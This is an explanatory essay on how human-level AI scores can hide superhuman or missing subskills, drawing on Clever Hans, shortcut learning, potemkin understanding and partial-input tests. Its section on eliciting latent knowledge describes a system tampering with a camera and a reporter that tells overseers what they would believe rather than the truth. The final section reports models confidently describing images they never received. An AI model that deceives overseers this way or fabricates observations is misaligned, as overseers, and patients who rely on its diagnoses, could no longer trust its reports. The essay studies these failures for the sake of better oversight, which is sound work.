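# Superhuman Subskills Behind Human-Level AI Performance, and What They Mean for Oversight

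## Human-level results and the skills behind them

Researchers often compare an AI system's score on a task with the score of a group of people, and call the system's performance human-level if the two are about equal. Most tasks draw on several component abilities, or subskills, such as perception, recall and inference, so a system can match the human score while being far better than people at one subskill and far worse at another. A subskill is superhuman if the system measurably exceeds the best people at it, whatever its total score. This matters most to overseers, the people or AI systems that judge, approve or train another system's behaviour, because they tend to assume that a system with human-level results reached them the way a person would.

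### Clever Hans

The same puzzle arose in Berlin in 1904, when Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans who seemed to multiply and divide, read words, recognize musical tones and work out the weekday of a given date. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made fraud look unlikely. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined Hans and found no deliberate signals, and no unintentional ones of any familiar kind.

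The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer inquiry, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. One control, described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), was to ask questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody could. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst also fitted Hans with blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly did not.

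With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse, Hans, had peered round the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, and by his count Hans still succeeded in about half of the "blind" trials. Because the blinders did not reliably block Hans's view, the test supported the wrong conclusion that he could answer without seeing.

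The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. He estimated that von Osten's own movement was at most a fifth of a millimetre.

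Clever Hans could not count, but he could read people's movements, a skill the spectators lacked. Stumpf admitted in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had not believed a horse could perceive "movements which escaped the sharp eyes of the circus-manager". In 13 trials of a timing experiment, trained observers who were watching for the questioner's head jerk missed it while Hans answered correctly. Modern retellings tend to leave this skill out. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), for instance, uses the case as an analogy for a critical failure in AI systems.

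It is harder to settle whether the skill was superhuman. Pfungst later took the horse's role himself, asking people to think of a word such as "up", "left" or "yes" and guessing it from tiny movements of their heads and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 trials. So people could learn to read such signals, although von Osten's movements were smaller than almost any that Pfungst recorded in the laboratory. Hans plainly outdid his audience, but nobody measured how he compared with a trained human observer.

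### Benchmarks, cues and shortcuts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A cue is any feature of an input that predicts the right answer, whether or not the task's designer meant it to. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the test data but does not use the ability the test was meant to measure.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the idea its current form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They classify decision rules by where they work. Some rules fit only the training examples, while others also succeed on new examples from the same source, which is the usual benchmark test. A shortcut is a rule that passes this test but fails when conditions change, whereas the intended rule keeps working. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars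 were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on location and shape earn the same score on the original kind of test, so more testing of that kind could never have told them apart.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on what people had in mind, and later work has looked for a definition that relies less on intention. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer y that the core part lacks, so P(y | core, spurious) differs from P(y | core). In deployment, the two probabilities are equal. A predictor that relies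 on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. This definition is precise but narrower than the original idea. In the stars and moons example, shape alone determines the answer, so location adds no information and the formula does not count it as spurious, although the network relied on it entirely. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition.

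Memorization means storing particular training examples well enough to reproduce them or their answers. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a pupil who learns a history book by rote and then does very well on a multiple-choice test about Hannibal's elephants. The pupil took a shortcut if the examiner wanted to measure understanding, but not if the examiner wanted to measure recall.

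Many of the relevant experiments, especially in medicine, report a score called the AUC (AUROC in some papers). It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can come from a poor cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose 40 of 100 patients at hospital A are sick, and 10 of 100 at hospital B. A rule that ranks every X-ray from A above every X-ray from B puts the sick patient first in 48% of sick-healthy pairs and ties in another 44%, for an AUC of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Within either hospital the same rule scores 0.5, because it uses no information about the lungs and ties every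 pair.

### Equal totals from unequal parts

The phrase "human-level" has a strict and a loose meaning, and neither describes a machine with the same mix of abilities as a person. In the strict sense, a human-level machine is at least as good as a human at every skill. The research group AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that the first such machine will be much better than a human at many skills, because skills improve at different rates. If a machine overtakes people at one skill after another over some years, it becomes human-level in this sense only when it catches up on the last skill. By then it is already ahead on all the others, in some cases by years. The argument assumes that progress is uneven and does not stall at human level, and it gives no estimate of how large the leads will be.

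*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored AI models on ten cognitive domains taken from a standard theory of human intelligence and found that their abilities were uneven, or "jagged". Models at the time were proficient in fields that rely heavily on knowledge but had critical deficits in storing long-term memories.

In the loose sense, a human-level machine is competitive with people, better at some things and worse at others. AI Impacts set this sense aside as hard to define usefully, since even a microscope may be worth more to a company than a worker. But this is the sense that an ordinary benchmark result supports. For example, suppose an exam has 60 recall questions and 40 inference questions. If people answer 70% of each kind correctly, they score 70. A model that answers 58 recall questions and 12 inference questions correctly also scores 70. On a new exam with only inference questions,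 people would still score 70%, but the model would drop to 30%.

Chess provides a real case of one ability, search, substituting for another, judgement. A grandmaster examines a few lines of play and relies on judgement to choose them. A classical chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each and the answers to those replies, down to some depth. It scores the final positions with a fairly crude formula, then works backwards to choose a move, assuming that each side picks its best move. With 30 legal moves a turn, looking six turns ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play, though good programs skip most of the hopeless ones. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, this way, though its sense of position was probably cruder than his.

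Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but it could not have adapted to a changed rule as easily as he could, so inferring a champion's judgement from its result would have been a mistake. Substituting one skill for another, which some researchers call "capability contortions", can leave gaps that no human player of the same strength would have. Amateurs have beaten very strong Go programs by exploiting such a gap.

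### When an ability counts as superhuman

A system can reach a right answer by an unexpected route without doing anything people could not do. It helps to keep three kinds of route apart:

- Perceptible cues: people could use them too, but the designer of the task did not intend it. Grass behind a cow is one.
- Imperceptible cues: they predict the answer, but people cannot detect them or make sense of them.
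- Out-of-range abilities: they are a legitimate way to do the task, such as recall or search, at a scale people cannot match. Long-context recall, which means finding and using details anywhere in a very long input, is an example when the input runs to a million words.

Only imperceptible cues and abilities beyond the human range involve anything superhuman. The literature on shortcuts rarely makes this distinction. For example, Pathak and colleagues' table of unintended cues includes emojis in sentiment analysis and rulers in photographs of skin, which anyone can see, alongside the frequency response of a microphone, which few listeners would notice.

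The best-known evidence for imperceptible cues comes from adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. In one experiment, they changed pictures just enough to make a network assign them to a different class, relabelled each picture with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have carried real information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) qualifies this finding, because some adversarial images exploit only a flaw in one model and no such pattern.

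*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* also makes "shortcut" a questionable label. A pattern that helps classify new natural images is hard to dismiss as an artifact just because people cannot see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognize them. The question matters in medicine, where models can tell a patient's recorded race from an X-ray and radiologists do not know how.

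The three kinds describe routes to an answer, so a single system may use all of them, and some cases fit more than one kind. For example, a model that has memorized thousands of leaked test answers has a memory beyond human range and uses it in a way nobody intended. Evidence that a route was unintended does not establish whether it needed a superhuman ability, or vice versa.

A claim of superhuman ability needs a human baseline, a measurement of what people can do on the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. The baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and the system is placed at a percentile within it. This suits a general profile of a system's abilities, but it is too low a baseline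 to support a claim of superhuman ability, because a sample of the public may not include a single radiologist or chess master. Burnell and colleagues also note that the top of a sample is hard to estimate. The baseline must also cover the subskill in question, because scores on a whole exam cannot show that recall, for example, was the superhuman part.

### Two errors an overseer can make

An overseer who reasons from human experience can expect competence that a model lacks or miss competence that it has. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance (how closely behaviour meets a standard of success) from competence (the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions). A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or be competent but perform badly after freezing in an exam. *Agentic Large Language Models*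 (2026) uses the same distinction to warn against reading human traits into a model too easily and against dismissing a capacity because it looks unfamiliar.

Admirers of the horse Hans credited him with too much. When he tapped three for two plus two, one educator took it as stubbornness that "might also be called humor". Geirhos and colleagues call the underlying habit the same strategy assumption, the belief that a result that looks human must come from a human method. They adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals, and advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. The rule would have correctly led people to doubt that Hans could do arithmetic. It helps less with the opposite error of underestimating an ability, because the shortcut itself may require a remarkable one. Stumpf at first ruled out the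 possibility that Hans was responding to visible movements because people had failed to see any.

Millière and Rathkopf identify two common mistakes that lead people to overlook competence in language models. The first is to blame a failure on a lack of the ability being tested when something else caused it. For example, models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to each sentence, because answering the question is an additional task. The second is to discount a success because the model's method isn't the human one. A model that adds by a general procedure no person uses is still competent at addition, unlike one that has only memorized a table of sums and fails on any sum outside it.

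A poor human baseline can produce this error even when the researcher isn't prejudiced. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples first, the models did as well as the people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

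## Theory: what a human standard can prove about a machine

Suppose a test-taker can answer each exam question in either of two ways, by recalling the answer or by working it out. Recall succeeds with probability r and inference with probability i, independently of each other, and one success is enough. The test-taker goes wrong only when both fail, so the expected score is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − i).

A person with r = 0.20 and i = 0.75 fails by both routes on 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 of the questions, and so scores 0.80. A model with the two values swapped also scores 0.80, though the person and the model would get different scores on other exams.

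| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New questions, where recall cannot help | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Questions that only recall can answer | 0.20 | 0.75 |

An overseer who has examined many people, and knows that they recall about a fifth of the answers, might assume the same of the model. Given a score of 0.80, the overseer would solve the formula for i and get 1 − i = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so i = 0.75. This is correct for the person, but for the model it puts inference 55 points too high and recall 55 points too low. The overseer would then expect the model to fail on one in four unfamiliar problems, when it will fail on four in five. The overseer would also expect the model to reproduce about one in five of the confidential documents in its training data, as a person would, when it may reproduce three in four.

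The algebra was sound, but the value of r came from people. Without a value for r, the score is one equation with two unknowns, and the model's inference could be anything from 0 to 0.80. The two test-takers still tie if recall and inference aren't independent, as long as the overlap is the same for both. Their total drops, to 0.75 at the lowest, if recall and inference tend to succeed on the same questions, and can rise to 0.95 if they cover different ones. The example also doesn't show that the model's recall is superhuman, since 0.75 is better than this person's recall but may not be better than the best people's.

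Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which estimates the abilities behind the result. A success rate on a set of mazes depends on which mazes the examiner picked, but the size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve does not. Burden prefers to measure capabilities because the point of evaluation is to predict what a system will do elsewhere. Capabilities are harder to measure because an examiner has to infer them from performance, using some theory of what makes a question difficult. Tests built for people rely on a theory of what people find difficult. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test that works well for humans, partly because dogs cannot read.

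### Keystone sets

A machine's pass on a human test is easier to misread than the dog's result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) works out what must be true for that pass to mean what it would for a person. It starts from the premise that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

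In their formal version, X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the one correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, so every member except f* is a human misunderstanding. F_l is the corresponding set for language models. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must equal f*, which means that only a person who understands the concept gets the whole set right.

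A small invented case, with four poems and four readers, shows how this can go wrong for a machine.

| Reader | Haiku | Haiku in capital letters | 5-8-5 poem | Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation, f* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model misled by capital letters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem alone is a keystone set, because both confused people accept it and only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The model also rejects it, but then rejects a good haiku because of its capitals. No person here makes that mistake, so the examiner had no reason to check for it. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend, for cases where f agrees with f* on all of S, yet f ≠ f*.

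A keystone set is therefore a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, because any model that passed would have to hold f*. But the mathematics requires only that no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f* on the whole of S. This is a weaker condition than the one Mancoridis and colleagues state, that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. The test would still work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or if they had others that people don't have but the keystone set happened to catch. In practice, teachers have a fair idea of what is in F_h from long experience of pupils' mistakes, but nobody has a comparable list for F_l.

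### How often models pass and then fail

To measure the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts by asking them to decide whether an example fitted a concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Some of the literary material came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized it.

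After giving a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27% of the examples in the classification task, which was reported as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

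That last answer suggests an inconsistent understanding of the concept more than a fixed misunderstanding. To test for inconsistency, the researchers had nine models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, under 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the formal argument, which assigns each model a single fixed interpretation.

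A second procedure needed no human markers. Each time a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had them write and grade slightly wrong answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the procedure can't detect a mistake that a model makes both when answering and when grading. But some mismatches may only show a failure to follow instructions, as when a model that understands the concept tries to write a wrong answer and accidentally writes a right one.

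A definition is a weak keystone even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues raise this concern. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications before checking whether a model could answer ten more questions about the concept correctly, and found only modest gains. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would do it in only about 35% of attempts.

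A more serious weakness is that no group of people attempted the same tasks. To answer the worry that the tasks were too hard, the researchers show examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. This is persuasive for those examples, but it gives no human failure rate to compare with the models' 40%. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias in which machines are scored against an inflated idea of human competence. The formal definition makes this bias more likely, because a single wrong judgement anywhere in X makes f differ from f*, and by that rule anyone who ever makes a mistake has failed to understand.

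All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates describe that generation. The argument about keystone sets does not depend on those rates.

### Contortion and compensation

In the recall-and-inference example, the model's memory makes up for the reasoning it lacks, which makes it a capability contortion, like Deep Blue's use of search. *A Definition of AGI* gives two examples from the models of 2025. First, the models could not store new long-term memories, so developers put whole codebases and long histories into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated context. Second, a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them, which hides both the poor recall and the lack of any lasting memory of its own experience. GPT-5 scored 57% overall on the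 paper's scale and 0% on long-term memory storage.

People also rely on notebooks and search engines, so relying on a support is not in itself a defect. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish contortion, where a support replaces a missing ability, from compensation, where it extends an existing one. The examiner tests the system with all its supports, then with damaged ones (such as a database with 30% of its entries corrupted or missing), and finally with none. Reynolds imagines two systems that both score 80% on retrieval with full support. One falls to 45% with damaged supports and 20% with none, so its original score came mostly from the support. The other falls to 70% and then 65%, so it had an ability of its own.

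Reynolds suggests counting a support as compensation if each step lowers performance by less than 20 points, and as contortion if the first step lowers it by more than 30 or the second brings near-total collapse. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses should also stay similar. He measures this by taking the correlation c between a system's scores on ten abilities before and after the change, averaging it over several such changes, and rescaling it as (1 + c)/2. Compensation requires a value above 0.7, and contortion means a value below 0.5. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, a loose match. The index also ignores overall decline and would stay at 1 if every score fell by half, so Reynolds reports the average level alongside it. His numbers are illustrative, and no measurements yet support the cut-offs.

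The method works for supports that an examiner can switch off. What a model memorized in training is stored in the same network as its other abilities, so the examiner has to write new questions that memorization won't help answer. Reynolds also recommends scoring systems with their supports damaged or absent, so a system that gets 90% with them and 45% without them is scored at 45%. That score is sensible if the worry is that the supports will fail, but it is the wrong one for an overseer who wants to know how much harm a system could do, because a person who misuses it will leave the tools on.

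### Strange intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* and Reynolds both combine separate abilities into one total but weight them differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think any such total is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weigh them, so they think there is no fact about where a machine falls on a single scale from less to more intelligent.

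In the opening example, if inference counts for 70% of the total and recall for 30%, the person gets 0.585 and the model 0.365. Swapping the weights swaps the totals. Reynolds would use research on human intelligence to choose the weights. Reasoning ability correlates with many other abilities in people, so his sample weights give it 14% and processing speed 6%. But this is another human standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that success on IQ-style puzzles correlates with wider ability, at best, only in humans. Reynolds presents his weights as a provisional guess, to be revised once researchers have data on AI systems.

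Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange to the extent that it does not. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A model that passes a human exam through recall is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. This combination is the most likely to mislead an overseer, because nothing in the model's behaviour looks unusual.

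Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange because its architecture, origins and goals differ so much from those of any animal, and they interpret its errors in that light. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because adversarial examples could fool them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the classifiers are responding to real information, as Ilyas and colleagues found, so the error reveals only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

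Neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has broad ability. This seems right, but it is of little help to an overseer. The theory predicts that a strange system will make surprising mistakes, but not where. And even if a blind spot is weak evidence about a system's general intelligence, it can still disqualify the system if it affects the job the overseer has in mind.

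### Unhumanlike behaviour and real competence

A machine may also make odd mistakes despite having an ability much like our own. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws this idea from child psychology. Babies expect things to fall, but they still drop their toys because they lack control of their hands. Researchers found this expectation by showing them a puppet show, where they stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Sometimes a fairer test instead confirms that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

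Firestone asks for the same care with machines, and one way to take it is to give them human limitations. Some of the alterations that fool image classifiers are too small for an ordinary 8-bit display to show, so people looking at the screen could not have seen them. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a model of the human retina and looked for alterations that still fooled several networks. When they altered a picture of a cat so that the networks took it for a dog, people who saw it briefly did too. Firestone makes a similar point about video games, where AI players often see the whole map at once and react faster than any human. Their strange tactics may come from those advantages rather than from a strange way of thinking.

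This complicates claims about superhuman perception, because the screen and the eye may account for part of the gap between human and machine performance. Still, an overseer can't use a cue that the eye can't pick up, no matter where the information is lost.

The reverse approach is to give people the machine's limitations. Image classifiers confidently give certain meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle". The classifiers have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

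In other cases the task itself has to differ. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. One team found that networks' accuracy collapses suddenly too when the patches are selected to suit networks. Earlier experimenters had selected the patches to suit people, so the networks seemed to decline gradually, and some researchers took this as a sign that networks recognize things in a fundamentally different way.

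One gap remained after all these adjustments. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little better than guessing. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network could not reliably beat chance after a million. Firestone concludes that those networks really lacked the ability. The tasks in the potemkin experiments have not had this kind of scrutiny, so it is hard to say how many of the failures would remain if they did.

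Firestone is mainly concerned with unhumanlike behaviour that hides a humanlike ability. Millière and Rathkopf also accept competence that works differently from any human's. They include too little computation as one of the things that can hide a real ability. They discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, can make a similar difference, just as a student may get a sum wrong in their head but right on paper.

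Reynolds takes supports away to find out what ability remains, whereas Millière and Rathkopf would suspect that taking away the student's paper had hidden an ability. Removing the paper shows how much a system depends on it, while leaving it in place gives a better idea of the most the system can do.

Memory can also interfere with reasoning. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for any pair of numbers, but its scores on new pairs stayed low until it lost the answers it had memorized. In the formula at the start of this section, a second route to the answer can only help, so the formula cannot represent this case, where recall hid an ability to infer.

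Some critics would object that human standards are the only ones available, because people are the only undisputed example of beings that think with language, and language models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. Researchers should use evidence to determine whether a model can do something. If the definition of an ability includes how a brain implements it, no computer could have that ability, whatever it did, and there would be nothing to investigate.

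None of this shows that the model that scored 0.80 mostly by recall is competent, because Millière and Rathkopf do not count memorized answers as competence either. Both they and Mancoridis and colleagues would therefore want to see how a model handles new cases, but they would interpret a failure differently. Mancoridis and colleagues would treat an error after a correct definition as itself a sign that the model lacks understanding. Millière and Rathkopf would first look for an obstacle, if possible by examining the mechanism inside the model.

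### Eliciting latent knowledge

An overseer who cannot infer what a system knows from its scores might try asking the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly when it knows more than its trainers. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose results they would like.

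Some actions would produce pleasing footage by interfering with the camera. To forecast that footage accurately, the predictor must represent the interference somewhere in its calculations, because what the camera shows afterwards depends on it. Those calculations would then contain information that the people don't have.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for training only in simple situations, where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. A reporter trained on these cases would ideally also answer honestly in situations people do not understand.

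Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, the predictor may record what is at every set of coordinates, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, the organization behind this work, describes learning such a mapping as the core difficulty. The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and answers with that. In the simple cases people are right, so the two reporters agree. If the system later fools the camera with a plan that nobody can understand, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

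Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss on the simple cases, so training on those cases does not favor the honest one. But suppose people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases. The direct translator disagrees with the labels on all ten, while a perfect human simulator matches them because it predicts the mistakes too. Labeling mistakes therefore lead training to reward predicting what the overseer would believe over reporting the information the system has.

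The simple cases resemble a keystone set that fails to distinguish between two interpretations. The interpretations agree on every question the examiner can mark but differ on the questions that matter most.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can come to know more than its overseer. First, the system may have more information. Astronomers, for example, had to infer Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Second, the system may make better use of the same information. A drone can send its operator everything its camera and laser scanner record, but the operator cannot interpret the scanner's points, which the drone uses to judge the shape and distance of objects. Better instruments may close the first kind of gap, but if the gap comes from a superhuman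 subskill, giving the overseer all the data will not be enough.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An honest system and one that imitates the evaluation can both behave perfectly by the training objective, and such a strategy has no basis for choosing between them. One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers also ask it about sunshine, but they have no measurements of it, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

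The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training might still produce an honest system in most cases. The theorem also applies to idealized systems that behave optimally however their environment changes. And it covers only strategies that do not favour one equally capable system over another, which excludes methods that examine a system's internal workings or favour honest reporters on some other ground.

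Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator and found a possible failure for each. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for further ideas, describes a strategy using pairs of situations that look the same on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. However, a reporter could change its answer because of some other hidden difference, rather than honestly reporting whether the diamond is safe.

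The original argument also relies on a strong simplifying assumption. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables where each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. They accept that real networks are messier, but they want a training method that works in every plausible case, so a method that fails in a simple case is not good enough. They also doubt that messier reasoning would make honesty any easier to train.

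This standard suits a search for guarantees, but it does not show what usually happens. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already contains a model of the scene. Neither their argument nor the theorem can establish how often training would produce a human simulator instead. Finding out requires experiments with human and AI judges.

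## Experiments that remove part of the question

Researchers can test an AI model without judges by withholding part of a question, just as Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders. They call this control a partial-input test. If a model answers questions about photographs almost as well without the photographs, its score is poor evidence that it can see.

The result needs a baseline, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A score well above the baseline shows that the remaining text contains enough cues to answer some of the questions. A score near it doesn't rule out cues, because a stronger model might find some that this one missed, or they may lie in the part the researcher removed, like the hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

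The test became prominent in 2018 through work on language inference, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined. Given "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", for example, "He is eating food" is undetermined. Paid workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their habits made some words clues to the label. "No", "sleeping" and "cat", for instance, tended to mark a false hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 35 points higher than the strategy of always choosing the most common label, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) recount in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

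### Questions about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) applied the test to four of the leading models of the time: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It used three general benchmarks of images and video, and three on radiology, microscopy and clinical medicine. Each model took every benchmark twice, once normally and once without the images or video frames. The prompt stayed the same, so it still referred to an image. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy in the second run. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

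In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked the models 200 open-ended questions about images but did not supply the images. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. For most models the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reported a licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd, though it had received neither image. Given the same question about the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail that fit its answer.

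Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage. The descriptions read like descriptions of real images, so an overseer who sees only the answer and the reasoning cannot tell whether the model received an image. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal results. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the failure more understandable but no safer, because an upload in a hospital can also fail and still be recorded as successful.

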